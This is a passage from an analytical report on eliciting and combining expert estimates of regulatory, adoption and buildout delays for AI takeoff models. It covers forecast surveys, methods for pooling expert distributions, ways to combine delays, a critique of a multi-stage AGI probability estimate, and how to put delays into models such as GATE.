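| Regulation | 50% chance by 2030 that the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | How long a restriction would last, and whether it would cover the developer's own research |
| Adoption | Generative AI assists 18% of US work hours in 2030 | Years from AI's ability to do a job until it does half of that work |
| Buildout | 92 gigawatts (GW) of hyperscale data centres by the end of 2030 | The fastest growth that builders could manage with unlimited orders |

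The regulatory forecast appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the panel's ninth wave of questions. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to EU AI Act powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

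On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released both, so the order did not meet the question's criteria. A takeoff model would still have to treat it as a friction, since it cut off foreign users. A restriction that did meet the criteria might last a week or ten years. It might also let the developer use the model in its own research, in which case the feedback loop that drives takeoff would continue.

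A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, reports the panel's earlier results on adoption. The experts expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, which implies growth of about 35% a year. These are forecasts of use on given dates, so they do not isolate the adoption delay. The market's own median for 2030 was about 24%, with a 20% chance that the share would exceed 50%, but the market was small and used play money.

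In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast that the world's hyperscale data centres, which have at least 100 megawatts of capacity each, will total 92 GW by the end of 2030. Superforecasters forecast 86 GW. The total was 36 GW in 2024, so reaching 92 GW would take growth of about 17% a year. The experts' forecast falls within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 GW.

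The 17% is better evidence of what experts expect in an ordinary decade than of how fast construction could go, so a modeller should not use it as the maximum speed. Some of the panel's forecasters thought the current boom was a bubble, and a person who expects orders to collapse will forecast little new capacity however fast builders can work. During a takeoff, buyers might order far more than they do now.

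The eighth wave included a question about which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions this question but reports no answers. A full ranking of the obstacles would help an analyst choose which frictions to ask about, but it would not give the size of any of them.

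Experts in the same wave did forecast when AGI will arrive, with AGI defined as AI that can outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. These imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050.

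The definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and few employers would replace staff at that price. If the cost halved every year, it would take another 2.3 years to match a human's pay. A model would have to add this time if it starts its adoption delay at the panel's AGI date rather than when AGI costs the same as human labour.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered growth again. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by at least 10%. Karger and colleagues' AI experts gave a similar figure, 5.3%, for the United States.

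Its questions on health show one friction more clearly, the difficulty of getting treatments to patients. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting treatment. Like a hospital's purchasing process or a bank's reorganisation, these obstacles come after the invention, so faster research does not directly remove them.

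### How the forecasts compare with events

The panel's best-known miss is a forecast about mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a survey of 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The survey asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040.

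OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026).

The breakthrough's timing is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 60% by the end of 2040, although the forecast is not wrong just because the breakthrough happened. If an expert thought the breakthrough was equally likely in each remaining year, that forecast would imply only about an 8% chance by the end of 2026. An expert who expected AI to improve steadily would have put even less probability on the first year.

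Forecasts of other abilities were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The test was small, though, and a reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them.

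The third case concerns the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before that survey had closed. All three cases reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, which participants in the 2022 tournament had underestimated too.

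The evidence does not show that the panel has also been too cautious about adoption and buildout. None of the forecasts on the data-centre question has resolved yet, because its first deadline is the end of 2026.

Some early data on adoption come from a quarterly survey described on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The share of workers using generative AI, the share of hours it assists and the time it saves have all risen steadily. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024, according to Poleg, a commentator who tracks the survey.

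That is about 21% more users each year. If each user's hours stayed the same, the assisted share of work would rise from the expected 4% in 2025 to about 10% in 2030, well short of 18%. But users are also turning to AI more often, which could close the gap. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Existing users could therefore use AI much more, so these figures do not show whether the panel's adoption forecast is too high or too low.

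So far, only the forecasts of AI's abilities have clearly been wrong. Experts who underestimate those abilities but correctly forecast AI's use have underestimated the friction that delays adoption. Suppose an expert in 2025 expected AI to be able to do a job in 2029 and to be doing half of that work in 2034, which implies a delay of five years. If AI can do the job in 2026 but still doesn't do half of the work until 2034, the delay is eight years. A modeller who shortens every delay in response to the mathematical breakthroughs could therefore make the estimates worse.

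Experts have raised their expectations of AI's effects only slightly. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI would have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. If those experts now expect more capable AI by 2040 than they did in 2025, such a small rise could mean that they also expect more friction, but it could equally mean that they had already expected most of that progress in 2025.

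### What it would take to turn these surveys into friction estimates

Neither survey's main results give more weight to people who have proved accurate. Karger and colleagues took the median for each quantile, and weighted economists by experience and region only so that the sample resembled the people invited. The panel's headline figures are also medians. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as the programming test, and to examine their views on other topics. For frictions, accuracy about adoption or construction would be more relevant than accuracy about AI's abilities.

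Karger and colleagues' survey contains questions that an analyst could use to try out Cooke's model. Respondents gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in output and productivity during 2026, and the revenue of the top AI company at the end of the year. But five questions are too few for weighting the respondents, and none of the five is about a delay. Four are about the general state of the US economy, so one recession could make several answers wrong at once.

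The monthly panel is better placed to fill the gap, because it already has hundreds of experts who answer new questions. It could ask the same people when AI will first be able to handle customer support at a human agent's cost, how many years will then pass before it does half of that work, and what share it will be doing at the end of 2027. The second answer would give an estimate of the adoption delay, and the third could be checked at the end of 2027 to test the experts' accuracy.

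## Combining experts and overlapping delays into one distribution

An elicitation produces a separate distribution from each expert for each friction. The analyst combines the experts' distributions for each friction, then combines the frictions into a distribution for the total delay. Both steps have a tempting shortcut that makes the result look more certain than the experts are.

### Two ways to average two experts

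Suppose two economists estimate how many years AI will need to take over half of US customer support once it is able to. One gives 1, 2 and 3 years as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The other gives 9, 12 and 15.

The analyst can average the two economists' distributions. For example, the first economist gives a delay under 5 years a probability of almost 100% and the second gives it almost 0%, so the pooled probability is about 50%. A simulation can do the same by picking one economist at random in each run and drawing a delay from that person's distribution.

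The shortcut is to average the quantiles: 1 with 9, 2 with 12, and 3 with 15. It is popular partly because the analyst doesn't have to fit a curve through each expert's three numbers. The table assumes that both economists' distributions are normal (bell-shaped).

| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance of 5 to 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 1 | 2 | 3 | Almost 0% |
| Second economist | 9 | 12 | 15 | 5% |
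| Average of distributions | 1.2 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 2.5% |
| Average of quantiles | 5 | 7 | 9 | 90% |

Averaging quantiles gives a 90% chance to a range that one economist rules out and the other thinks very unlikely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) give a similar example in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, where averaging turns ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 into 5 to 6. They call the practice "a very common and rather severe mistake."

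Both averages have a mean of 7 years, so the difference is in the spread. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives a formula for two experts whose distributions the analyst averages:

variance = average of the two variances + (difference between the means)² / 4

The economists' standard deviations are about 0.6 and 1.8 years, so their variances average 1.8. The 10-year gap between their means adds 10² / 4 = 25, which brings the pooled variance to 26.8. The pooled standard deviation is 5.2 years, compared with 1.2 for the average of quantiles. The 1.2 would stay the same if the second economist's whole range moved fifty years later, because the spread of averaged quantiles does not depend on how far apart the experts' estimates are.

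Averaging the experts' distributions preserves their disagreement, but the pooled median is a poor summary of it. With equal weights, the median is 4.5 years, a delay neither economist expects. It would be 3.3 years if the first economist had 51% of the weight, and 8.2 years if the first economist had 49%. A report on such a panel should give the chances of delays in different ranges, such as under 3 years or over 9 years, and not use the median as its headline result.

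### How accurate each average is

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) makes the best case for averaging quantiles. It compares the two methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the long-running American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles was more accurate, both when the averaged distributions were too narrow and when they were too wide.

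Expert panels have produced nearly the opposite result. Cooke applied the classical model's calibration test to 49 studies. The test rejected the averaged quantiles at the 5% level in 28 of them and the averaged distributions in only 2, about what chance would produce. Averaged quantiles were roughly twice as informative, however, and the two methods had nearly equal average scores, 0.14 and 0.15, on the product of calibration and information. For a takeoff model, calibration should count for more, because a range that is too narrow leaves out the very short and very long delays that are most important to explore.

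An analyst can't tell in advance whether averaging quantiles will hurt calibration. In a study of oil prices and emissions, the averaged distributions had a calibration score of 0.88, while the averaged quantiles scored about two in ten billion. In a study of IQ and earnings in India, the scores were 0.70 and 0.45. Both panels had experts whose ranges did not overlap, but averaging quantiles did much more harm in the first study because of where the true values fell. For a target question, nobody knows the true value yet.

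Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians also gave worse best estimates. The typical error was 29% larger than with the median of the averaged distributions, and 46% larger in their later paper.

Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, list studies of electricity prices that favour each method and a study of wave heights in which the two did about equally well. They propose a compromise between the two averages and report good results for weekly forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19, but the analyst tunes the compromise on past forecasts, which a friction study does not have.

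Taylor and Meng also explain why the better averaging method depends on how well calibrated the experts are. Averaging distributions gives too wide a range when each expert is well calibrated, but averaging quantiles can give too narrow a range when each expert's own range is too narrow. Most experts in past panels have been overconfident, and nothing suggests that experts on AI delays will do better. Averaging distributions is therefore the safer default for frictions, with either equal or performance weights.

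Averaging quantiles does have a proper use in a friction study. Cooke recommends it for interpolating between two conditions, such as estimating a pollutant's spread 15 km downwind from experts' judgments for 10 km and 20 km. Suppose an expert gives quantiles of 3, 5 and 9 years for AI that can do almost any remote job, and 2, 3 and 5 years for AI that outperforms the best humans. For AI halfway between, 2.5, 4 and 7 years is a sensible estimate. Averaging the distributions would instead treat the halfway case as equally likely to be either level, and could make its estimate more uncertain than either of the originals.

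### When to report two views

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging the experts' distributions can produce two peaks, whereas averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always produces one. Two peaks are a good reason to reread the experts' written explanations. If one group counted the years before AI could do the work and the other did not, the question was unclear and the experts should answer a corrected version.

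If the experts understood the question and still disagree about how the world works, the analyst should publish both views alongside the pooled distribution. One group might think that firms will keep their staff until contracts and software come up for renewal, while the other thinks that new firms built around AI will take the customers. The pooled distribution would then have two peaks, and the height of each would depend on how many experts with that view agreed to join the panel. If five of eight panellists favour the short delay, that alone doesn't make it 62.5% likely.

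Some researchers, including Granger Morgan, advise against combining experts' estimates unless a policy decision requires it. That is too strict for someone who needs an input for a model, but they can run the model once with the pooled distribution and once with each view. The separate results are more useful if a government would prepare differently for a 2-year delay than for a 12-year one, but the pooled result is enough if both views lead to much the same takeoff.

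### Delays in sequence and side by side

Two delays run in sequence if the second can't start until the first has ended. A hospital can't install an X-ray system before the FDA authorises it, so the total delay is the authorisation time plus the installation time. Delays run side by side if they start together and AI has its effect only once both are over. If a regulator reviews a product while its maker builds the data centres to run it, the total delay is the longer of the two.

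Suppose regulation takes 1 or 5 years and buildout takes 2 or 6 years, each with probability one half. The last two columns give the probability of each combination, first if the delays are independent and then if they are always both short or both long.

| Regulation | Buildout | Total in sequence | Total side by side | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
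| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 25% | 50% |

If the delays are independent, the mean total is 7 years in sequence and 4.75 side by side:

(3 + 7 + 7 + 11) / 4 = 7

(2 + 6 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4.75

If the delays are linked, so that both are long or both are short, the mean is 7 years in sequence and 4 years side by side. A link never changes the mean of a sequence, but it does change the chance of extreme totals. Here it doubles the chance of an 11-year sequence from 25% to 50%. A link shortens the average side-by-side wait because a short delay in one process is no longer paired with a long delay in the other. If one delay were always long when the other was short, the sequence would always take 7 years and the side-by-side mean would rise to 5.5 years.

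The average delays are 3 and 4 years. A modeller who combines only these averages, by taking the longer one, gets 4 years, which is too low unless the delays are fully linked. The error grows with the number of delays. If five delays run side by side and each has a 50% chance of ending within two years, the chance that all five do is only 3% if they are independent, compared with 50% if they are fully linked.

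Adding upper quantiles errs in the other direction, by overestimating the total. Suppose two delays in sequence each have a normal distribution with a median of 4 years and a 95% quantile of 7. The 95% quantiles add up to 14 years, but if the delays are independent, the 95% quantile of the total is about 12.2 years, because the two delays are rarely both very long.

Many real delays overlap only partly. For example, builders might be able to start two years into a five-year regulatory process. If construction takes six years, the total delay is 8 years (the longer of 5 and 2 + 6), compared with 6 if both started together and 11 if construction had to wait for the process to finish. Engineers and permitting officials know how early work can begin, so the analyst should ask them and draw the order of the steps before calculating the total. The analyst also has to convert buildout estimates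 from limits on growth, the recommended unit, into the years needed to reach a stated capacity.

### Asking experts how delays are linked

Frictions can share causes. A public backlash against AI could slow both product approvals and permits for data centres, while a race with another country could speed up both. Strict product rules could also shorten the queue for grid connections by reducing demand for computing. AI's ability would be another shared cause, but questions that specify the level of ability already account for it.

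Past data will rarely show how strong these links are. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) find in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* that in many fields the relevant data are often unavailable or too expensive to collect. A model still has to include the links because they can affect its output in complex and often unexpected ways, as Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles point out in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*.

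The most natural question asks for the second delay given the first. Suppose an expert has said that regulation and buildout each have a 50% chance of being long. The analyst then asks, "If you learned that regulation had taken 5 years, what would be your probability that buildout takes 6?" An answer of 50% means the expert sees no link. Suppose the expert says 80%. The analyst should also ask about the case in which regulation took 1 year, because the two answers have to average to the original 50%:

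0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If the expert says 40% for the second case, the average is 60%, so one of the three numbers has to change, and the expert should choose which. Asking the question in reverse gives another check, since an expert with these probabilities must also assign an 80% chance to long regulation given long buildout.

The probabilities an expert gives for two delays limit how strongly those delays can be linked. If an expert gives long regulation a 30% chance and long buildout a 20% chance, then the chance of long buildout given long regulation can't be above 20/30, or 67%. An answer of 80% would contradict the two earlier estimates.

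With the coherent answers of 80% and 20%, the probability that both delays are long is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The mean total delay is still 7 years if the delays happen one after the other. It falls to 4.3 years if they happen at the same time, which is between the results for independent and fully linked delays.

Actual delays can take any length, so the analyst can ask for the probability *p* that the second delay exceeds its median if the first exceeds its own. A common way to join the two distributions, the normal copula, then needs a correlation of

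correlation = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

where the angle is in radians. A *p* of 50% gives 0, and 80% gives 0.81. The formula assumes that the link has the same general form for ordinary delays as for extreme ones. Because a crisis might lengthen everything at once, it is worth asking separately what happens to the second delay if the first exceeds its 95% quantile.

The number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three frictions to ten with five, even before the analyst varies the level of AI ability. A grid engineer on the buildout panel may also have no idea how the FDA would behave. Both problems are smaller if every panel answers under the same stated conditions, such as a major backlash and no backlash.

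Suppose a backlash has a 50% chance. The regulatory panel gives long regulation an 80% chance with a backlash and 20% without, and the buildout panel gives long buildout 70% and 30%. If nothing else links the two, the chance that both are long is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 31%

Assuming independence would give 25%. Neither panel had to judge the other's subject. A simulation would first draw whether the backlash happens, then pick an expert from each panel and draw each chosen expert's delay given that outcome.

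Researchers know much less about how well experts judge links between quantities than about how well they judge single quantities, and have barely begun to study how to score such answers. The analyst should therefore also calculate the total with no link and with the strongest possible one, and need not elicit the link if the two results are close.

### The 0.4% estimate for 2043

The best-known attempt to combine obstacles to advanced AI by multiplying probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The paper sets a high bar for transformative AGI, which must be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

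| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power increases massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
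| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The steps for regulation and for chips and power are closest to the frictions in this report, and together they reduce the result by a factor of about three. Without them it would still be only 1.2%, so the low figure comes mostly from the steps about learning, cost and robots. The estimate dates from 2023, and those steps in particular would need updating today.

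The arithmetic is valid even though the steps affect each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. This is equivalent to the side-by-side calculation, because everything is ready by 2043 only if the slowest condition is met by then. In the regulation and buildout example, the chance that both delays were short was 25% if they were independent and 50% if they were linked. Similarly, if the ten probabilities were estimated without considering the links, the true chance of meeting all ten conditions could be as high as 16%, the smallest of the ten.

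Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that something like this had happened. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an outcome into many stages, giving each a reasonable-looking probability and multiplying them to get a tiny one. People find it hard to imagine how different the world would be once several unlikely steps had succeeded, so the probabilities they give later stages stay too close to what they expect of today's world. They may also forget other routes to the outcome.

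Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that AI able to automate research would speed up the automation of physical work, so success at the early steps should make robots much more likely. Another commenter pointed out that the 70% for war depended heavily on Taiwan, where chip production is concentrated. If the world had already expanded chip production massively, Taiwan would matter much less. That commenter also thought heavy regulation would slow the technical steps, so if those steps had succeeded, regulation would probably be lighter.

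Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the objection that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They agreed that it does, but said their steps were general enough to cover many routes and their estimates were properly conditional. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, assumed a world that builds factories and power plants far faster than today's, and they would have given a much lower number without that assumption. They thought a world close to transformative AI would face a higher risk of disruptive regulation and war. They also invited critics to put in their own numbers, and predicted that few would get above 10%.

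In the discussion, they called the point about Taiwan a great criticism and accepted that their figure might depend too much on where chips are made now. The same commenter noted that the list has five events that could derail progress but omits events that could put it back on track, such as an international race. Giving three such events a 5% chance each, the commenter got a total of about 14%. That calculation is generous, because it assumes that any one of the events would be enough even if progress were decades behind. With 1% each, the result is still about 3%, eight times the original. One of the two replied that including such events was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

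The defence of the method is better than the defence of the 0.4%. Another commenter said that the fallacy Yudkowsky described rested on only two examples, and that businesses get decent estimates by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps when they predict how many visitors will become customers. But a business can measure each step, whereas all ten probabilities here are guesses, and small errors compound. Their geometric mean is 58%. If it were 70%, the product would be 2.8%, and at 80% it would be 10.7%.

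Christiano also argued that war and regulation lengthen timelines and do not belong in a list of separate events that must all go well. A three-year regulatory delay would cause a 2043 deadline to be missed if everything else is ready in 2041, but not if everything else is ready by 2035. The 70% therefore mixes the length of the delay with the date of the technology, much as a forecast of adoption by 2035 does. An expert can avoid this by giving the delay in years for a stated level of AI, and the modeller can then calculate the chance of missing any deadline.

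Experts who estimate approval, purchase, installation and retraining separately may not notice how far these stages overlap, so adding up their estimates can overstate the total delay. The analyst can check by asking the same experts to estimate the whole delay directly. If the stages add up to 14 years and the direct estimate is 8, the experts should look for overlap that the sum counted twice or a stage that the direct estimate left out before either number goes into the model.

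## Putting elicited delays into a takeoff model

An elicited delay can enter a takeoff model in four ways, and the right one depends on what the friction holds up.

| Entry point | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add the delay to the model's output date | The friction acts after the AI exists and does not slow work on the next AI | Approval of an X-ray system |
| Change a parameter inside the feedback loop | The friction slows AI research or the investment that pays for it | A compulsory wait before developers use a new model in research |
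| Cap the growth of a physical input | Supply cannot grow faster, whatever buyers pay | Transformers for data centres |
| Give a probability to a blocked run | The event may never come | A permanent ban on large training runs |

### Adding the delay to the model's date

Suppose a takeoff model gives 2030 or 2034, with equal probability, as the year when AI becomes able to do a certain job. The AI then has to wait for a regulator's approval and for new data centres, and the two delays run side by side. With the independent delays from the earlier example, the wait is 2 years with 25% probability, 5 years with 25% and 6 years with 50%. If the wait does not depend on the model's date, there are six possible outcomes:

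| Model's date | Wait in years | Date of effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 2032 | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 5 | 2035 | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 6 | 2036 | 25% |
| 2034 | 2 | 2036 | 12.5% |
| 2034 | 5 | 2039 | 12.5% |
| 2034 | 6 | 2040 | 25% |

The average wait is 4.75 years, so the mean date moves from 2032 to 2036.75. The new median is 2036, because the chance of a date before 2036 is 25% and the chance of 2036 or earlier is 62.5%. Adding the median wait of 5.5 years to the model's median date of 2032 would instead give 2037.5.

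The wait may also depend on the arrival date. Suppose regulators and builders would be less ready in 2030, so the wait after an arrival that year is always 6 years, while after an arrival in 2034 it is 2 or 5 years with equal probability. The mean is still 2036.75, but the effect comes in 2036 with 75% probability and in 2039 with 25%, instead of at any point between 2032 and 2040. It is therefore worth asking experts whether an early arrival would lengthen the wait.

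This method changes when an AI ability has its effect, but not when AI gains the ability. It suits delays from product approvals and slow purchasing, as long as lost sales do not reduce chip spending by much. It is the wrong method for anything that slows AI research itself.

### Why a six-week pause may cost only two or three days

Inside the feedback loop, the stated length of a delay is a poor guide to its effect. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities was only 2 to 3 days.

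Some rough arithmetic shows how the effect can be so small. Anthropic's researchers keep working, but for six weeks they have to use an older model when they would otherwise have had the new one. If the new model would have made their research 6% faster, they lose

42 days × 6% = 2.5 days of progress

The 6% is only an illustration. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, researchers would lose half of what they could have done in those six weeks, and the delay would be far longer. Later in a takeoff, the same pause could therefore set research back much further.

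A rule that applies to every new model has a much larger effect for its length:

| Rule | Stated length | Modelled effect |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts late (Lifland) | 6 weeks | 2–3 days |
| Developers wait before using each new model in research (Lifland) | 14 days | About 2 weeks for AI that can take over all AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
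| The same wait (Gould and Bostock) | 14 days | 37 days for superintelligence |
| A longer wait (Gould and Bostock) | 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence |

A toy model shows why a repeated wait can cost more than its stated length. Let *A* be the ability of the best AI, and suppose it grows in proportion to the ability of the AI that researchers are allowed to use:

growth of *A* per year = 1.39 × (*A* as it was one waiting period ago)

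With no wait, *A* doubles every six months and grows tenfold in 1.66 years. With a wait of 60 days, or 0.164 years, *A* still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate *r* that satisfies

r = 1.39 × e^(−0.164 × r)

The solution is about 1.15. Tenfold growth now takes 2.01 years, so a two-month rule causes a delay of roughly four months. For short waits, each 2.7-fold increase in ability adds about one waiting period. The four-month delay is close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days partly by luck, because the doubling time and the tenfold distance are invented.

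An analyst should ask experts how long developers will have to wait, whether the wait will apply once or to every new AI model, and whether research can continue in the meantime. The takeoff model can then calculate the effect on takeoff. Experts who estimate "how much later takeoff will come" have to work out the effects of a feedback loop in their heads, and few grid engineers or lawyers have practice at that.

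Adding a delay to the final date cannot represent every friction in the loop, because some frictions can make the acceleration fade. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress, slow adoption has this effect if it pushes the total strength of the loop below 1.

### Capping a physical input

Suppose a takeoff model calls for data-centre capacity to grow by 25% in the first year, 60% in the second and 150% in the third, while the experts' limit is 50% a year. Without the limit, capacity would grow fivefold:

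1.25 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 5

1.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.8

With the limit, it grows only 2.8-fold. The limit has no effect in the first year because orders are still below it. Lowering growth by the same proportion every year would wrongly slow the first year too.

A fixed cap assumes that higher prices do not bring faster construction. *GATE* makes a different assumption, that faster expansion is possible but increasingly expensive:

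total cost = value added + *a* × (value added)² / (2 × existing value)

Here *a* is roughly the time, in years, over which builders could double the stock without serious extra cost. If existing data centres are worth $100 billion and *a* is 2 years, adding $50 billion in a year costs $75 billion, and adding $100 billion costs $200 billion.

The buildout question proposed earlier can supply this parameter. It asked how fast capacity would grow if buyers paid up to twice the 2026 price. Under GATE's formula, the last unit added costs 1 + *a* × *g* times the normal price, where *g* is the year's growth. If builders charge what the last unit costs them, then

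2 = 1 + a × g, so a = 1 / g

A forecast of 50% annual growth implies an *a* of 2 years, and a forecast of 20% implies 5 years. The conversion reverses the order of the quantiles, since the fastest growth gives the smallest *a*. The formula also counts replacements for old equipment as additions, so the analyst should add replacements to the expert's growth figure.

A second question, about how much capacity would grow if buyers paid four times the normal price, can show whether GATE's formula or a fixed cap fits the expert's view better. With an *a* of 2 years, the formula implies growth of 150%. If the expert says 60%, they think paying more would add little further speed, and a cap of about 60% fits better.

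Laws can cap inputs too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on research that makes AI more capable. It roughly estimates that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters.

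elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare this with making developers use older models for research. They expect a cap to slow progress at once, and see the benefits of a lag as more long-term. In a takeoff model the two rules could give the same final date by very different paths, so a modeller should not replace one with the other just because the total delay matches.

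### Giving a block its own probability

If experts in the earlier example see a 25% chance that a government will permanently block the use of AI, the modeller should stop a quarter of the runs before the effect occurs. The chance of an effect by 2036 then falls from 62.5% to 46.9%, and the median moves from 2036 to 2039. The mean is no longer defined, because some runs have no date.

It is clearer to report the block as the chance that the effect never comes, together with the median date if it does. Entering the block as a very long delay would make the result depend mostly on a number that nobody estimated. The mean date would be 2048 with a delay of 50 years and 2061 with a delay of 100 years.

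The probability of a block may also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If a government has a 5% chance each year of imposing one, the total chance is 14% over three years and 40% over ten. A slower takeoff would then give opponents more time to stop it, so other frictions that lengthen the takeoff would also raise the chance of a block. The analyst can ask experts for the yearly chance at each level of AI ability and use the model to calculate the total risk.

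Many published forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to take over all AI research would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a reader puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at 70% under that assumption, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it at 20%. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 0.8 × 70% = 56%.

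### What GATE can take

GATE calculates the choices of a planner who wants to maximise people's consumption and, by default, knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Real investors know much less. Besides the adjustment costs, the model has three settings for frictions, all off by default.

One setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute it takes to automate work. They start with beliefs about this and revise them as results come in, which can make them invest more cautiously. An elicitation could inform this setting by asking lenders what they expect and how quickly evidence would change their minds.

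Another setting, the "wedge", represents underinvestment in research. A company that pays for a discovery captures only part of its value, so it spends less than would be best for society. With a wedge of 2, the planner counts only half the true benefit of research spending. Economists of innovation could estimate that ratio, though it measures weak incentives rather than a delay in years.

The third setting concerns workers whose tasks AI has taken over. By default they move instantly to the remaining tasks. With the setting on, they can never move. The difference is small early in a takeoff and very large later. If AI does a share *f* of tasks and is so plentiful that only the remaining tasks limit output, free movement multiplies the effective supply of labour by

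1 / (1 − f)

compared with no movement. That is a factor of 2 when AI does half the tasks and 10 when it does 90% of them. If labour has an exponent of 0.6 in the production formula, output differs by factors of 1.5 and 4.

Most labour economists would expect some, but not all, displaced workers to move to other tasks, and GATE does not yet have a setting for this. Running the model half the time with each existing setting is a poor substitute. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks and half of the displaced workers move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has 5.5 times as many workers as before, and output is 2.8 times what it would be if no one moved. Each run in the mixture would instead show either no gain or a fourfold one.

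Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future. It also warns that the program that solves the model can fail for some combinations of parameters, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump. A friction study especially needs this check, because using the experts' 5% and 95% quantiles will push the model's parameters towards unusual values.

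### Judgement in the AI Futures Model

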